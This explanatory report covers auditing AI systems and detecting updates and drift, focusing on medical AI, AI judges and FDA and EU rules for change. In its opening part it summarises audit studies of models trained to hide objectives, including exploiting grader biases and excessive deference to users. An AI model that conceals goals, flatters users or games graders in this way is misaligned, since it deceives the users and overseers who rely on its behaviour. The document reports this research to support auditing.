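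Access to a system's internals could make testing much more efficient. Similarly, a tester who could open a four-digit combination lock and see whether each digit was right as it went in would need at most 40 attempts to find the code, instead of 10,000. Casper and colleagues write that auditors with a model's weights can fine-tune it to see whether a suppressed ability comes back, and can look for signs of particular concepts in its internal calculations. They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to information such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which can show where to look for problems.

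An experiment at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), provides modest evidence that tests of outputs can miss a hidden objective. The researchers trained a model to give the kinds of answers that it believed automated graders overrate, such as recipes with unnecessary chocolate. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only send prompts, did not.

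This is weak evidence because there were only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the fourth team. The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the result which mattered more. The result supports outside-the-box access at least as well as it supports inspecting a model's internals.

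*AuditBench* (2026), a larger comparison, points the other way. It contains 56 language models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, that they do not disclose when asked. An investigator, itself a language model, tried to identify these behaviours with different sets of tools. Some tools for examining the models' internals helped, but the investigator did best with tools that needed only the models' replies, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts. This shows that internal access alone does not guarantee a better audit. Such access may still be useful, because the investigator may have interpreted the internal evidence poorly, and a human specialist might have learned more from it.

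Access to a model's internals also leaves some faults undetected. An auditor who had examined only the weights of Claude Sonnet 4 in August 2025 would have missed Anthropic's routing fault, and one who had examined only Grok's weights that May would have missed the instruction about South Africa. Nobody can yet reliably work out how a large model will behave by inspecting its weights. Jones and colleagues warn that using the weights to optimise for a bad reply may find prompts so strange that no user would ever send them, and may still miss dangerous ones if the search looks in the wrong place.

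Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for a safety audit, where someone has to vouch for a system's behaviour in situations that no test has covered. Monitoring for updates often requires much less. An observer can show that an endpoint has changed by finding only one difference that chance can't explain, and can look for it wherever it is easiest to see. Showing that no harmful behaviour has appeared would require ruling it out in every situation.

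## Medical AI: separating a changed system from changed patients

An auditor can send a model the same prompts before and after an update, but a hospital that tracks a diagnostic system on its own patients can't assume that the patients have stayed the same. If the system was right about 90% of patients last year and 85% this year, the developer may have made the software worse, or the patients may have become harder to diagnose. Both can happen at once, since researchers often recommend updating medical models as patients change.

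### Two kinds of shift

Hatherley describes several causes of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it now receives. A hospital may replace its records software, so the same facts reach the model in a different format. Wealthier people may move into the area, bringing a different pattern of disease. After a celebrity is diagnosed with a rare condition, many more people may seek tests for it.

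If $x$ is everything the software receives about a patient and $y$ is the correct diagnosis, the probability of seeing a patient with both is

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$$

A shift in inputs changes $P(x)$, the mix of patients, while a shift in the relation between inputs and outcomes changes $P(y \mid x)$, the chance that patients who look the same to the software have a given disease.

Suppose a system is right about 94% of patients under 65 and 82% of older ones. If two thirds of the patients are under 65, its overall accuracy is 90%. If only one third are, it is 86%, although the system is as good as before on each age group. This is a pure shift in inputs. A new virus that causes the same cough and fever as influenza would instead shift the relation between symptoms and diagnosis. The patients' records would look familiar, but the usual diagnosis would more often be wrong.

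### A detector for changed inputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a standard way to detect a shift in a single input, such as age. It compares the share of patients at or below each age in an earlier period, $F_1$, with the share in a recent one, $F_2$, and takes the largest gap:

$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

With $n$ patients in each period, a gap above about $1.36\sqrt{2/n}$ is significant at the 5% level. For 500 patients per period, this threshold is 0.086. In the example above, the share under 65 fell from 0.67 to 0.33, so the test would almost certainly raise an alarm.

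The test doesn't use diagnoses, so a hospital can run it every day. For the same reason, it can't detect the new virus. It can't detect a software update either, because an update doesn't change the patients' ages.

Testing each input separately can also miss a change in how inputs combine. If half of the patients smoke and half are over 65, the smokers might be mostly older people one year and mostly younger people the next, with both totals unchanged. With 50,000 patients per period, however, the threshold falls to 0.0086, so a harmless shift of one percentage point sets off an alarm. To find out whether a shift has affected accuracy, the hospital needs correct diagnoses.

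### Where five points of accuracy went

A hospital that still has the old version can run it on this year's patients. Suppose it scores 86%:

| | Last year's patients | This year's patients |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 90% | 86% |
| New version | not tested | 85% |

If $A(v, p)$ is the accuracy of version $v$ on patients $p$, the total loss splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{A(\text{old}, \text{last}) - A(\text{old}, \text{this})}_{4 \text{ points}} + \underbrace{A(\text{old}, \text{this}) - A(\text{new}, \text{this})}_{1 \text{ point}} = 5 \text{ points}$$

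The change in patients accounts for four points of the loss and the update for one. If the hospital went back to the old version, it would recover only one point. "Patients" here includes everything outside the software, such as new scanners or a change in how doctors define the disease.

The split can depend on the order of the comparison. If the new version scored 92% on last year's patients, the update would have raised the score on those patients by two points, and the change in patients would have lowered the new version's score by seven. Both calculations give a total loss of five points. For a hospital deciding whether to keep the update, the comparison on this year's patients matters more.

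This method requires the old version to be available, which a customer of a hosted model can't count on. It is also harder to use with what Hatherley calls continuous updating, in which a model keeps learning from new data, because there may be a different old version every week. A gradual rollout can partly make up for a missing old version. If accuracy falls by five points at a hospital that received the update and by four at a similar hospital that hasn't received it yet, the update probably caused about one point of the drop. This comparison assumes that the patients changed in the same way at both hospitals.

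The hospital also needs recent cases with reliable diagnoses, which can take a long time to obtain. In the main study of Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a lung disease, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026, *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*). Doctors who supply the correct answers should not see the system's output first, because it can mislead them. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a mammography study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

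Small differences require many cases. By the sample-size formula used earlier for failure rates, detecting the four-point effect of the patients takes about 1,030 cases from each year. Detecting the one-point effect of the update would take about 19,400 cases per version if each version saw different patients. Running both versions on the same patients is much more efficient, because only the cases where one is right and the other wrong affect the result. If those cases make up a share $\delta$ of the total and the accuracies differ by $d$, the number of patients needed is roughly

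$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\delta}{d^2}$$

If the update corrects errors in 2% of cases and introduces errors in 3%, then $\delta$ is 0.05, $d$ is 0.01, and the hospital needs about 3,900 patients. A hospital that sees 1,000 such patients a year would need nearly four years of cases, so hospitals that use the same system would do better to pool their cases.

### Fibresolve's second version

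Fibresolve analyses chest CT scans to help doctors tell idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, from more than 200 other lung diseases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised it in 2024, along with a plan for later changes. The first version uses only the scan, while the second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air they can forcefully breathe out after a full breath.

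Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues, some of whom work for Fibresolve's maker, IMVARIA, ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Their published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified as having the disease, of 83 | 34 | 37 |
| Correctly identified as not having it, of 217 | 188 | 191 |

The versions disagreed on about ten patients. Since the new version got six more right, it must have corrected eight of the old version's errors and introduced two of its own (negative flips). If an update were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of improvement.

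Each version indicated the disease in 63 patients. The paper reports a p-value of 1.00 for the difference between the versions, apparently because its test compared these counts rather than how often each version was right.

The company's plan required evidence that the new version was at most ten percentage points worse than the old one. The new version passed easily. The proportion of patients with the disease that it identified rose by 3.6 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to +9.1). But ten points is a generous margin. With an interval this wide, a version that found four fewer patients than the old one might also have passed this comparison, although the plan set separate minimum values for accuracy.

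This was a test on stored cases, not monitoring of live use. It isolates the effect of the update because both versions were tested on the same patients. A test like this would fill the empty cell in the earlier example's table. But registries and clinical trials collected the cases between 2005 and 2018, so the results don't show how well either version works on today's patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues also warn that a set of test cases stops being independent once its results start to guide revisions.

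Changes in patients' records can also change which version of Fibresolve a patient's result comes from. When a patient's forced vital capacity is missing, as it was for 29 of the 300, the new version falls back on the old one. If a hospital measured forced vital capacity less often, more patients would get the old version's answer without any update from IMVARIA.

### When the judge changes too

Systems that write text have no answer key like the confirmed diagnoses in Fibresolve's test. An AI scribe, for example, listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. One company's scribe drafts notes for more than a million consultations a week, far more than clinicians could review. Developers therefore use AI judges, models that grade another system's output against written criteria.

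Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a judge is usually a language model itself, so its developer can update it under the same name. They also cite an audit of three commercial scribes in which changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. If a scribe's scores fall, the cause may therefore be a change in the scribe, the patients or the judge.

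*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a fixed set of human-graded outputs to separate changes in the judge from changes elsewhere. The current judge regrades one of these outputs at regular intervals, and the software tracks the gap between its score and the human score. Changes in the monitored product cannot affect the stored outputs, so a lasting change in the gap has to come from the judge. Li uses e-values to decide when the evidence is strong enough, the same betting method that Stability Monitor uses for endpoints.

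If $g_i$ is the gap on the $i$th regrading, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $q_0$ is its average at the start, a bet that the judge has become more lenient pays

$$e_i = 1 + \lambda_i (g_i - q_0)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet. Suppose the judge's scores rise by 0.05, which raises the rescaled gap by 0.025. With a constant bet of 1.5, each regrading would multiply the stake by about 1.04. For one grading criterion and a 5% false alarm rate, the alarm goes off when the stake has grown 40-fold, after about 100 regradings if the scores did not fluctuate. If the judge regrades one stored output for every ten new ones, the hospital would receive 1,000 new notes in that time.

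A stricter judge can make the product look worse before the stored outputs show that the judge has changed. Li's method therefore waits for a set number of further outputs after an alarm about the product, and attributes the alarm to the judge if the stored outputs also trigger one in that time. It correctly identified a change of judge model in all 60 trials, and stricter judge instructions in 110 of 120 trials when it waited for 300 outputs. However, if the product and the judge both get worse at about the same time, the method attributes the alarm only to the judge.

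Li also tested two common alternatives. Repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised an alarm in 75% of trials in which nothing had changed. Page–Hinkley, a classic method for detecting changes, stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected a real change to a more lenient judge only 8% of the time. None of the data was medical, so the rates may differ for clinical notes.

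Stored outputs have a limitation of their own. A judge may grade them as well as ever but do badly on new kinds of patients. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend pairing them with clinicians' reviews of new cases. For a scribe, the two checks should respond as follows:

| What changed | Judge's scores on stored notes | Clinicians' verdicts on new notes |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | Change | Stay the same |
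| The scribe | Stay the same | Change |
| The patients | Stay the same | May change |

The pair distinguishes a changed judge from a changed scribe or changed patients, though it could miss a change in the judge that affects only new kinds of notes. To tell a changed scribe from changed patients, the hospital would still have to run the old scribe on new consultations.

Abou Mrad and colleagues also propose tracking how often clinicians disagree with the judge on a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart. Each reviewed case adds a weight $w_t$ to a running total that cannot fall below zero:

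$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + w_t)$$

A chart designed to detect a rise in disagreement from 10% to 20% adds ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69, to a running total for each disagreement and ln(0.8/0.9), or −0.12, for each agreement. While the rate stays at 10%, the total tends to fall back to zero. After a rise to 20%, it gains about 0.044 per case, so it would take about 68 cases on average to climb from zero to an alarm threshold of 3. A risk-adjusted chart uses a different expected rate for each case, so a disagreement adds less where disagreement is common. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, so Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend reviewing the system, the judge, the grading criteria and the mix of patients.

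Even a stable judge can mislead developers who use it to choose updates. Suppose an AI scribe omits an instruction to seek emergency care if chest pain returns, and the judge's criteria don't cover follow-up instructions. If the developer keeps whichever prompt scores highest, such omissions may persist or become more common while the scores improve. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore want clinicians who haven't seen the judge's scores to compare the old and new systems. They present their specific requirements as proposals that still need testing.

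### Approving changes before they happen

In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA proposed an alternative for AI in 2019, and Congress authorised it in December 2022. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the planned changes without applying again.

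The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. As in the December 2024 edition, a plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the planned changes and the performance the changed device must achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed in advance, and release the update.
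- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

A planned change is exempt from a new submission only if the manufacturer follows the protocol. FDA warns in the December 2024 edition of its guidance that deviating from a plan would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. The guidance covers both updates that people release and those that software makes automatically.

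The law also limits how the changes can affect later products. Many manufacturers get clearance by showing that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before the planned changes. A device altered by a series of small updates therefore can't become the standard for other devices without further review.

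Few manufacturers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2023 and 2025. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of them (5.4%) had plans. Use may be growing, since Innolitics' *2025 Year in Review* counts 30 plans among 295 devices cleared in 2025. If both counts cover the same kinds of devices, only 13 of the other 499 had one.

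Dabek and colleagues call the low use a possible missed opportunity to improve devices. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues argue that improvements could take years to reach patients under the older system, and that re-testing on known cases is much more efficient than running a new clinical study for every revision. Their argument is strong when changes are small and well defined, like Fibresolve's, but weaker when the patients are changing too, because re-testing on old cases can't show whether the update suits the new patients.

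The FDA's rules also do not specify how to evaluate an update selected by an AI judge. According to Abou Mrad and colleagues, the guidance on plans calls for developers to keep test data separate and justify their standards for correct answers, but it sets no validation thresholds for AI judges. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, but does not say what evidence a judge-selected change needs.

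### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. Their providers must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, and repeat it after a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and recorded in the technical documentation, much as the FDA exempts changes under an authorised plan.

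These rules don't yet apply to medical devices. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as deciding which emergency calls to answer first, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the EU's existing medical device law governs changes to these devices, mainly through manufacturers' quality systems and oversight by notified bodies, the organisations that assess devices.

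Khan and Saeed (2026), in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, find that the Act doesn't specify how precisely a provider must describe future changes, and that its idea of a substantial modification has no direct equivalent in medical device law. They suggest treating retraining as a substantial modification if it alters clinically relevant performance recorded in the technical documentation. Taken literally, this could require a new assessment even when retraining improves performance, unless the provider had planned the change.

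Khan and Saeed apply their reading to a chatbot that decides how urgently patients need care and is built on another company's general-purpose model. If that company retrains its model, the chatbot may rank patients differently even though the hospital has changed nothing. Khan and Saeed would treat this as a substantial modification, which would require new tests, an updated risk assessment and a way to restore the last validated version. The chatbot's provider can only meet these requirements if it knows that the model has changed, so they recommend contracts that oblige suppliers to report such changes.

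Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Khan and Saeed interpret this to cover real-world performance, results for different groups of patients, drift and software updates. In the United States, *From Bench to Bedside* notes that draft FDA guidance from 2025 discusses monitoring plans to detect drift in the data. Such monitoring could detect the four-point loss that the change in patients caused in the earlier example, whereas approving updates in advance could not.

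Paragon Health Institute's *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues against monitoring every AI device in this way. It would reserve AI-specific surveillance for devices whose outputs are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients, and rely on ordinary safety processes for the rest. Matching surveillance to risk is sensible, but predictability is a poor guide to which devices will lose accuracy, because a model that always gives the same answer for the same scan can still do worse when the patient population changes.

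### What hospitals and doctors can see

The FDA reviews the full plan before it authorises a device. The manufacturer then records each planned change in its own quality system, without a new submission. Users see less of the plan, since the public summary leaves out trade secrets. The FDA's 2024 edition recommends that the summary include the planned changes, the testing methods, the performance requirements and how users will learn of updates. It also recommends that the labelling warn users that updates may affect the device's performance. After changes, it recommends that manufacturers revise the labelling to describe them and give the device's current performance. These are mostly recommendations, although the law allows the FDA to require labelling and some notices.

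Eglovitch reports that 74% of the plans Dabek and colleagues studied covered how users would be notified. Among devices whose plans did, 70% used changes to the labelling or instructions, 33% used messages in the software, 30% used direct correspondence and 18% used release notes. Labelling provides a lasting record but, like a changelog, is little help to a doctor in the middle of a diagnosis.

The technical documentation goes to assessors and authorities, not to doctors, but the AI Act also gives users some information. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe any changes the provider planned in advance. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to keep logs, and Khan and Saeed think these should include the model's version. If they do, a hospital that can read the logs can tell which version assessed each patient and check whether accuracy changed on the date of an update.

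Missing information may also matter for safety. Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 FDA-authorised AI devices and found that those lacking information about their supporting clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. This association does not show that the missing information led to recalls, and it concerns clinical evidence rather than update notices. Devices with reports of incorrect use had an estimated recall rate 3.3 times as high, but with an uncertainty interval of 0.97 to 10.7, there may be no real difference.

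Even a detailed notice of an update doesn't solve the problem of update opacity, and a hospital can't determine from it how much of a fall in accuracy the update caused. To find out, the hospital needs to run the old version on data from its own recent patients. It could ask for temporary access to the old version in the same contract that requires the supplier to report changes.
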